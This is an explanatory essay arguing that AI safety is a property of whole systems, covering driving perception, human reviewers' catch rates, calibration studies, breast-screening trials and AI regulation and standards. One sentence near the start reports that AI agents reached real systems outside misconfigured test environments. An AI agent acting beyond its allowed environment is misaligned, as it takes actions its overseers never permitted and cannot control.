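A system can fail even when no component makes an error that its score would count. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes brittle interfaces between the parts of a conventional self-driving car. A planner may, for instance, work with delayed or simplified data from the perception software. If detections arrive 0.2 seconds late, a car at 50 km/h has travelled 2.8 metres before the planner receives them, but the detector's score on recorded images is unchanged. A closed-loop test can also miss this problem. The simulation in *Check Your Blind Spots* applies each action in the same time step as the image it is based on, so it does not penalise slow processing.

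Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, discusses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). According to the most probable explanation, sensors in the legs produced a brief signal when the legs unfolded, which engineers knew could happen. The software treated this signal as contact with the ground and shut down the engines about 40 metres up. The sensors and the software each worked as specified, but their specifications were incompatible.

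Configuration errors can cause similar failures. In several incidents in 2026, misconfigured test environments let AI agents reach real systems outside the test. A detector's score also doesn't show whether a mechanic has mounted the camera at the wrong angle.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system and emerges from how its parts interact. Making each part more reliable doesn't necessarily make the system safer, because parts that all work as specified can still interact dangerously. A system can also be safe with unreliable parts if its design keeps their failures from doing harm.

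Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this to language models in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). In one of their examples, a phishing email may have the same text as an honest marketing email. The harm comes from the link it contains and who sends it to whom. A model asked only for the text doesn't have this information, so testing or training the model alone cannot settle whether its output is safe. They recommend putting many defences elsewhere, such as in email filters.

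If two carmakers use the same detector but one connects it to a badly chosen braking threshold, their cars will have the same detector scores but different accident rates. No formula that uses only those scores can therefore give the right accident rate for both.

A well-chosen component measure can still predict how a system's results will change if the rest of the system stays the same. Tyre grip is not the same as safety, for example, but more grip shortens the stopping distance of a given car on a given road. Wang and colleagues cite supporting work by Waymo's researchers. Within one family of driving models, open-loop error and closed-loop failures both followed a power law as the researchers increased data and computing. The relationship between the two measures did not hold across different architectures.

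This is consistent with the results from the 20 checkpoints, which also came from one design. Waymo's researchers varied their models over a wide range and used the overall prediction error, whereas the negative correlations among the checkpoints involved two collision measures and models of similar quality. The checkpoints' overall score correlated positively with driving performance.

When Liao and colleagues trained SparseDrive, an existing driving model, with more weight on locating the side of each object nearest the car, its collision rate fell by nearly 30%. This is encouraging, but SparseDrive's developers originally counted collisions by comparing its plans with recorded traffic. If Liao and colleagues did the same, the improvement still needs to be confirmed in a closed loop.

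A carmaker can use the same approach for its own detector. It can run several versions in the complete car, in simulation and on a test track, to find out which detector measure best tracks late braking and collisions. That measure can then help screen new versions with less full-car testing. The relationship holds only for the design in which the carmaker measured it, and a new planner, a different camera position or a change in how drivers use the system can all break it. Training the detector on the measure can also break it, because the score may then improve without better braking.

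## When a person checks the model's output

Many systems rely on a person, such as a radiologist who reviews a scan or a manager who approves a refund, to catch the model's errors. In a fault tree, the model's error and the reviewer's failure to catch it are inputs to an AND gate, as with the driver in the braking example. But the reviewer's failure rate can depend on the model's, so a better model can make the system worse.

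Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer catches 80% of its errors. The share of cases in which an error gets through is

$$0.05 \times (1-0.80) = 1.0\%$$

The developers then switch to a model that is wrong in only 2% of cases. The reviewer now rarely sees an error, grows inattentive and catches only 30% of them:

$$0.02 \times (1-0.30) = 1.4\%$$

The new model makes 60% fewer errors, but 40% more errors get past the reviewer. It improves the system only if the reviewer still catches more than half of its errors. To find out, someone has to measure the *catch rate*, the share of the model's actual errors that the reviewer catches, with the new model in ordinary use. The reviewer's accuracy when working alone doesn't give this number, and the same is true when one model checks another.

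A log of corrections doesn't give it either. The reviewer in the example corrected 4% of the old model's outputs and corrects 0.6% of the new one's, so a manager who read only the log might think the model had become almost seven times as good. To find the missed errors, someone has to recheck a random sample of the outputs the reviewer approved.

Measuring the reviewer's catch rate takes a lot of checking when errors are rare. A thousand outputs from the new model contain about 20 errors. If the reviewer caught six of them, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 12% to 54%, which includes the break-even value of 50%. Testers can plant extra errors to get a larger sample, but a reviewer who sees more errors will probably pay more attention.

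Reviewers can also change right answers to wrong ones. If the inattentive reviewer does this to 1% of the new model's right answers, the system's error rate is about 2.4%, which is higher than the model's error rate without a reviewer.

### Learning when to distrust a model

People can learn to catch more errors if they find out quickly which outputs were wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour was most common and its confidence in that answer. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether they had judged correctly. The AI was wrong half the time, and its confidence was the only clue because the colours were actually equally common.

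In the standard version, high confidence usually meant a right answer and low confidence a wrong one. Participants caught 52% of the AI's errors in the first ten of 50 trials and 82% in the last ten. In an overconfident version, where even wrong answers typically had a confidence of about 50%, the catch rate rose from 38% to 81% as people learned to discount the inflated numbers. They had much more trouble when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. Their catch rate then reached only 65%, and 44% of participants never learned the pattern well.

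Few jobs offer such good conditions for learning. Participants saw about 25 errors in nine minutes, whereas a reviewer whose model is wrong in 2% of cases must check about 1,250 outputs to see as many. The reviewer may also never find out which approvals were mistakes. Radiologists in breast screening read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. A cancer they miss may not be found for a year or two.

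### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

Someone who asks a chatbot about symptoms supplies its input and reviews its output, and either step can go wrong. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

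Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Bean and colleagues collected 600 responses from each group and also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

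| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People with a language model chose the right action about as often as people without one. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for the people without a model.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with about 95% when they received the full scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important symptoms, and the user mentioned more later in only seven of those. The models made mistakes too. When two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the same kind of chatbot advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

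Second, people often didn't use the right suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were right. The conditions in people's final answers were right 38.7% of the time, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. This step reduced accuracy more than the first, since a relevant condition appeared in at most about half as many final answers as conversations.

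The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% may overstate the problem. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so answers that named more conditions were more likely to count. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model answering alone may well have named more. The gap was much smaller for the choice of action, which allowed only one answer. The models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues leave open whether newer ones would help people more or only perform better alone.

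Tests without human participants would not have predicted the result. In several cases, the models scored above 80% on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, while people using the models scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

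A developer therefore has to test the system with the people who will use it. Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness*, include this requirement in a rating scheme for AI systems. A system can get the top rating for knowledge of its performance only if someone has measured how well users do their own task with it.

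Medical training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors made only slightly better diagnoses with a language model. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it.

### Showing the model's confidence

One way to help people decide which outputs to accept is to show them the model's confidence. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that this helped people trust the model more when it was likely to be right and less when it wasn't, but it wasn't enough to improve the decisions that person and model made together. One reason is that the person also needs information the model lacks. If the person and the model are each right on 60% of the cases where the model's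 confidence is low, accuracy is the same whichever of them decides those cases.

Explanations can even make matters worse by raising people's confidence without improving their accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw the answers of an AI that was right about 76% of the time, and were told so, but their own accuracy was 49.8%. With explanations added, their accuracy was 48.8% and they were more confident. The published statistics imply a sample of only about 27 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from explanations.

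Better calibration may not change what people do. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) asked people how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity after seeing a rain forecast, or to approve a loan after seeing a repayment forecast. Calibrating the rain model cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.008. People reported about the same trust in both versions, and their decisions followed each version's forecasts about equally closely. The results were the same for the loan forecasts.

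Nizri and colleagues then distorted the calibrated probabilities, showing people more extreme numbers to correct for how they interpret them. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. Under the formula the researchers used, someone treats a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 10% as about 17%. With the adjusted numbers, people's decisions followed the forecasts more closely, but the researchers didn't measure whether the decisions were better.

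*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) reports that people's final answers were more accurate when the advice they saw was made to look more confident than it should have been. Participants answered a question, such as which period a painting came from, then saw the advice and could change their answer. The advice was presented as coming from an AI but was the average answer of earlier participants, and it was roughly calibrated before the researchers raised its confidence. In a repeat with British participants, the change raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on photographs of cities.

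This is probably because people had been ignoring good advice. In the first round of data on paintings, participants were right 64% of the time alone and 76% after seeing the advice, while the advice was right 90% of the time, so following it more often was bound to help on average. The same change would also make people accept more of the wrong advice, and it could lower the accuracy of an expert who is right more often than the model. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts, and they advise against using the method in practice, partly because it can mislead people.

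### Calibration for a particular person

Even a rational person may be unable to make the best yes-or-no decisions with a perfectly calibrated model, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They assume that she becomes more willing to act when either her own confidence or the model's goes up.

Suppose a doctor either doubts or suspects that a patient is ill, and a model outputs either 40% or 60%. The four combinations are equally common, and the table gives the share of patients who are ill in each.

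| | Model outputs 40% | Model outputs 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor doubts illness | 10% | 80% |
| Doctor suspects illness | 70% | 40% |

The model is perfectly calibrated, since 40% of patients in the first column are ill and 60% in the second. The doctor's judgement is also informative, because illness is more common among patients she suspects of being ill (55%) than among the others (45%). But when the model's output and the doctor's judgement both suggest illness, the patient is probably healthy. This could happen if a harmless scar leads both to the same error.

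The best policy is to treat a patient when either the doctor's confidence or the model's, but not both, favours illness. This is the right decision for 75% of patients. A sensible doctor wouldn't discover this policy, because it means withholding treatment when she and the model agree that the patient is probably ill. If she becomes more willing to treat whenever her confidence or the model's confidence in illness rises, her best policy is to treat everyone except patients in the top left cell, which is the right decision for 70% of patients.

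Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a model *human-aligned* if such reversals don't occur. The size of the worst reversal is the *maximum alignment error*,

$$\max_{h\le h',\;a\le a'}\bigl[\Pr(Y=1\mid a,h)-\Pr(Y=1\mid a',h')\bigr]$$

where $a$ and $h$ are the model's and the person's confidence that the answer is yes, and $Y$ is 1 if it is. In the example, the error is 0.40. When the model outputs 60%, the share of ill patients falls from 80% to 40% as the doctor's confidence rises.

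Developers can fix this by calibrating the model separately for each level of the person's confidence. The model would then output 10% or 80% when the doctor doubts a patient is ill, and 70% or 40% when she suspects illness. If she treated only the patients above 50%, she would be right 75% of the time. The system has to record her confidence before it shows its output, and its developers need enough past cases at each level of confidence. A correction fitted to one doctor may not suit another.

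The same researchers tested the idea in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), using a card game with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's probability and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in all three main groups, but the researchers varied its alignment by skewing which cards the players saw. Players whose first guess was not the best one were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the best guess in the two better-aligned groups than in the third.

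That comparison is partly confounded because the groups also saw different cards. A fourth group saw cards skewed in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI to the players' confidence. The recalibration reduced the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, but players chose the best guess only about 2 percentage points more often. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger gain from a better correction, but so far the practical benefit looks much smaller than the theory allows.

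### Breast screening

Breast-screening trials count the cancers that a person and a model find and miss together, so researchers don't have to predict how the two will work together. The largest randomised one is the Swedish MASAI trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its main result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

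The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the usual one, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software rated each mammogram's risk, sent the high-risk ones to two radiologists and the rest to one, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of mammograms in the software group went to a single radiologist.

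| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which also reports that the software cut the radiologists' reading work by 44.2%. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of healthy women it cleared.

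*Interval cancers* are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. They are roughly the cancers that the whole system missed, although some tumours grow only after the screening. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the usual rate, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial's designers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the top of the interval is an increase of 18%, so the new procedure passed. The result supports the claim that the procedure misses at most slightly more cancers than two radiologists do, but not that it misses fewer.

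The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have harmed the women.

Other ways of combining radiologists with software have also done well. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, one radiologist and the software together found about as many cancers as two radiologists. In South Korea, where a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram, adding software raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women without significantly changing how many were called back. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against pooling these results with MASAI's, because the trials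 were designed to answer different questions. In Germany, a study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, but it was not randomised.

The task may explain part of the contrast with the medical chatbots. A radiologist sees the same image the software analyzes, so no information is lost in describing symptoms, and the radiologist knows how to judge what the software marks. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where software marks possible abnormalities in images.

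The procedure also matters. In ScreenTrustCAD, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists read the images without seeing the software's result, so it couldn't make them less attentive to a particular image. MASAI's radiologists had the software's help and still performed well, perhaps partly because two people read the riskiest images.

The trial measured how well the radiologists and the software did together, not how often radiologists caught the software's errors. If a hospital switched to a more accurate version, the radiologists might rely on it more. The hospital would therefore have to keep counting interval cancers, which takes about two years.

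## What standards, regulators and auditors accept as evidence

A company that sells a product containing a learned model, such as a car or hiring software, often has to convince an outsider that the product is good enough. The outsider can examine the model (how often a car's pedestrian detector misses someone), the system (whether the car stops in time) or the process (whether the company checks its data and retests after updates). Evidence at one level is a poor guide to the others. A company can follow every procedure and still produce a poor detector, and a car with a poor detector can pass a braking test thanks to its radar.

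### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Act sets no numerical threshold. Under Recital 74, the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so a level that is acceptable now may not be in a few years.

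Providers must declare their system's accuracy, and the metric they used, in the instructions for use. Article 9 also requires them to test the system against metrics and thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit its purpose. In effect, providers choose the metrics and thresholds themselves and have to justify them.

These duties apply to the system rather than the model, but the Act's "AI system" can be narrower than the end system. The Act covers human oversight in a separate article, so a provider could presumably declare how well a medical chatbot performs alone without measuring how well people perform with it. The two differed greatly in the study described in the previous section.

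The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws (Annex I). The Act mostly exempts cars and aircraft, which follow their own sector's rules, but lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they update those rules.

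A check of documents can reveal little about how well a system performs. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* turns the article into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and whether it has completed and recorded robustness tests. A detector that misses half of all pedestrians could get a "yes" on both if its provider had documented that error rate and recorded completed robustness tests. The list is unofficial, and a regulator could still decide that the detector's accuracy was not appropriate.

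### The European standards

Technical standards are supposed to make "appropriate" more specific. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, harmonised standards can give a "presumption of conformity", so authorities assume that a company following the standard also complies with the parts of the law it covers. The Commission has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write such standards for accuracy, robustness and several other areas.

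The main standard CEN and CENELEC have finished so far, EN 18286, covers the quality management process. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records that it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and lists it as taking effect on 14 October. The standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was still a draft in June. The Serbian version, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025), closed for comments in January. Two related drafts, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and one on cybersecurity, went out for comment only in May. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the publication date for the cybersecurity standard.

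To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft can skip the final vote if national members approve it at the comment stage. Comments from that stage are then left for the next version, so the first edition may contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out. A published standard creates the presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

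### Cars and aircraft

Some rules do set a number, usually for the whole vehicle. The National Academies compare United Nations Regulation 157 to a driving test. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention, and each system must pass standard scenarios before the car can go on sale. In one, a slower vehicle cuts in ahead. If the speed difference is $v$ metres per second, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds

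$$\frac{v}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds}$$

provided that the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds. For a difference of 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.2 seconds. A manufacturer can meet it with a fast detector and ordinary brakes or the other way round, because the regulation doesn't set a miss rate for the detector.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is the main international document on AI safety in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard and must review after three years. It builds on the older standards ISO 26262, which covers hazards from faults, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards from systems that work as designed but not well enough. Engineers derive requirements for the AI from the vehicle's safety goals, show that the data are suitable,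 test the result, write an assurance argument and monitor the vehicle in use. They must choose and justify figures such as SMIRK's 7% miss rate themselves.

Aviation already limits catastrophic system failures to fewer than one in a billion flight hours. Makers of conventional flight software support the claim that a system meets this limit partly by tracing every piece of code to a requirement, which is impossible for the millions of parameters in a neural network. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, proposes "learning assurance" instead. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA expects applicants to define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that the data cover those conditions, and bound how much worse the model may perform on new data. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. In November 2025 EASA published a first formal proposal for comment.

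### Guidance on testing

The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) is an overview of assessment methods, and part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods, such as the certification described earlier. Neither part sets a pass mark. Part 1 defines robustness as maintaining performance under *any* circumstances, which no system can do, so a tester has to choose which circumstances to test.

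NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends that organisations measure performance in conditions similar to those of actual use and document how far the results generalise, but it lets them decide how much risk to tolerate. The National Academies doubt that such general techniques are enough when a learned model is part of a safety system.

NIST's newer guidance is more specific about tests. AI 800-2, a draft from January 2026, describes good practice for running automated benchmarks on language models. AI 800-3, a report from February, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. Accuracy on the wider set is closer to what a buyer needs, but only if that set resembles the buyer's own use.

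| Document | Level | Number, method or justification | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | System | Justification, with declared accuracy | Law, but applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EN 18286 | Process | Method | Published |
| UN Regulation 157 | System | Number | In force |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | System, model and process | Method and justification | Published 2024, voluntary |
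| EASA concept paper | Model and process | Method and justification | Guidance since 2024, formal proposal since November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Model | Method | Parts 1 and 2 published, voluntary |
| NIST framework | System and process | Justification | Voluntary, under revision |

### A list of requirements for robustness audits

Most of these documents leave others to judge whether the evidence is good enough. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues tried to work out what an auditor should cover. They screened 2,890 records from a search for research on assessing robustness and kept 74 studies. They then grouped similar passages relevant to audits and turned the groups into 43 requirements. For example, an audit should state which conditions it covers, check the quality of the test data and record what the auditor could not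 inspect.

In July and August 2026, practitioners rated each requirement from 1 to 5. Of the 1,720 people invited from GitHub and LinkedIn, 128 gave usable answers. Overall, 81% of ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree", and the share was at least 72% for every requirement.

That support is weaker than it sounds. One of the highest-rated requirements was that an audit should check data quality, which few people would dispute. About four in five respondents had at most three years' experience of assessing robustness, more than half were under 25, and only a third had taken part in a robustness audit or assessment. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge the limited experience and the bias towards favourable answers, and they haven't tried the requirements in a real audit. Their literature search also required terms such as "interview" or "survey", which probably excluded much of the technical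 research.

The written comments were more informative. Several respondents wanted requirements to depend on risk, so that audits don't overburden harmless systems. Others pointed out that using a technique such as adversarial training doesn't prove that a model is robust, so the auditor has to check whether the technique worked. Two respondents noticed that the list omitted models, data and services from other companies, and the researchers added a 44th requirement to cover these. Auditors should now identify such dependencies, assess what would happen if one failed or changed, and state how limited access to them restricts the audit's conclusion.

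Owotogbe and colleagues conclude that robustness tests on a model aren't enough to show that the deployed system is robust, because failures can also come from data processing, other software, output controls or the way people use the system. Their survey can't prove this, but the earlier example of two cars with the same detector and different accident rates supports it.

### Three ways to assess a system

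*On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes a much narrower method from the French research programme Confiance.ai. The engineer starts with a requirement that states the largest tolerable change in the model's behaviour at a given strength of disturbance. For example, a detector's accuracy may fall by at most 5 percentage points under a certain amount of blur. The engineer blurs the test images, runs the detector and compares its accuracy with the original figure. If accuracy falls by 4 points, the detector passes. If it falls by 20, the engineer can stop testing, but if it falls by 6, the engineer can reduce the blur until the drop is within 5 points.

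That last option is useful for finding how much blur the detector can tolerate, but a detector that passes only with weaker blur hasn't met the original requirement. A buyer would have to check the blur strength in the report. Because the method measures only change, the classifier that always outputs "dog" would pass at any strength.

In the Trust Calibration Maturity Model of Steinmetz and colleagues, an expert rates a system, not just its model, for a particular task. The system gets a level from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions: performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. It must meet every criterion for a level to reach it. The performance level reflects how well people know the system's performance, not how good that performance is.

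In one of two examples from Steinmetz and colleagues, a group of neural networks that detects earthquake waves in Italian data reached level 3 for performance. The researchers knew that it found about 80% of the waves, give or take 5 percentage points. ChatGPT with GPT-4 reached only level 2 for answering questions about nuclear science, because its makers and users had tested it on general science questions but not on that task. The ratings can therefore show a buyer which evidence is missing, but a system at level 3 is not necessarily better than one at level 2. Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge that some criteria are subjective.

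| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Owotogbe and colleagues | A claim about a system, and the evidence for it | A list of matters an audit should cover |
| Confiance.ai | A model, test data, a disturbance and a limit | Pass or fail, or the disturbance the model tolerates |
| Steinmetz and colleagues | An expert's knowledge of a system and a task | Five levels from 1 to 4 |

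None of the three papers contains evidence that systems that do well under its method fail less often in use. Awadid and Robert report trials on weld inspection, demand forecasting and visual inspection in factories, but the results are confidential. To test any of these methods, researchers would have to assess many systems before release and then count failures per use, which is difficult because few companies record how much people use their systems. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest an easier first step, which is to have several auditors assess the same system and compare their conclusions.

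In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Martinez and colleagues propose that assessors attack the system as well as reviewing its documents. The assessors try to fool the model, tamper with the software around it and test it on unusual inputs, then work out how each problem would affect the system's ability to serve its purpose. One attack is to edit the file that contains the threshold for taking action, without changing the model or its scores.

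### Fixed thresholds or a reasoned case

A fixed threshold lets a regulator compare products and refuse one that falls short. A standard of "appropriate" is harder to enforce, even with penalties like the AI Act's, which Owotogbe and colleagues put at up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Companies can design a product to pass a test without achieving what the test is meant to measure. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. With learned models, this can happen without deliberate cheating. If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes known scenarios, it may be good at little else. The National Academies therefore suggest that an independent committee regularly update, randomise and modify the scenarios.

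A supplier can also pass by luck. Suppose a rule requires 95% accuracy and lets suppliers test on 200 cases of their own. A model whose true accuracy is 94% will pass about 34% of the time. If its supplier draws three separate test sets and reports only the best result, the chance of passing rises to about 71%. A useful threshold therefore needs a minimum number of cases and a rule that suppliers report every attempt.

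The right threshold for a component depends on the rest of the system. In the earlier fault tree, the neural network was allowed to fail in up to 0.149% of encounters if drivers failed to brake in 5% of them. If drivers failed to brake in 20%, even a perfect network wasn't enough. A single legal limit on the network's failure rate would therefore be too strict for some cars and too lax for others.

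A reasoned case can take all this into account, but it depends on the assessor's skill and independence. The company usually knows far more about the system than the assessor and can choose measures on which its product does well. It could also test first and then set the threshold just below the result, which is presumably why the AI Act requires providers to define thresholds beforehand. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that standards bodies fix the minimum evidence for a claim and let tests and thresholds vary with the use.

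It seems most sensible for regulators to set a fixed numerical limit on harm to people, where one is available, and to accept a reasoned case for the components, as in aviation. Unlike a limit on a detector's errors, a limit on accidents means the same thing for every design. Testing can't confirm the strictest limits, such as one accident in a billion hours, so for those the regulator has to rely on a reasoned case for the system as well as its components.

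### What to re-examine after a change

All this evidence describes one version of the system under particular conditions. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before sale and another after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend reassessment at planned intervals and after events such as retraining, a failure or a newly discovered attack. One of their respondents warned against repeating the whole assessment after every minor change, so someone has to work out which conclusions a change affects.

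| Change | What to re-examine |
|---|---|
| New version of the model | Failure rate, calibration, thresholds, joint failures with any backup, and how many errors reviewers catch |
| New threshold or other setting | Misses and false alarms of the whole system |
| New camera or scanner | Accuracy and calibration on its images, and the check for unfamiliar inputs |
| New place or group of users | Operational profile, base rates and how people use the output |
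| Another company updates a model or service that the system uses | Every claim that relied on the old version |
| Gradual drift | Accuracy and calibration on a fresh labelled sample |

The last two changes can happen without any action by the company. A contract can oblige suppliers to announce updates, and Owotogbe and colleagues suggest keeping an inventory of every outside model, dataset and program in the system. The company has to monitor for drift and decide in advance how large a change will trigger a reassessment.

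If a carmaker supported a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with 3,000 failure-free encounters, retesting a new detector from scratch would take another 3,000. Comparing the new detector with the old one on recordings costs less. If they give the same output throughout 3,000 independent recorded encounters, then by the rule of three they differ on at most about 0.1% of encounters, so the new version's failure rate is at most about 0.1 percentage points higher than the old one's. The carmaker could then claim a rate of about 2 in 1,000 for the new version without further driving, as long as the recordings match current driving conditions and the rest of the car is unchanged.
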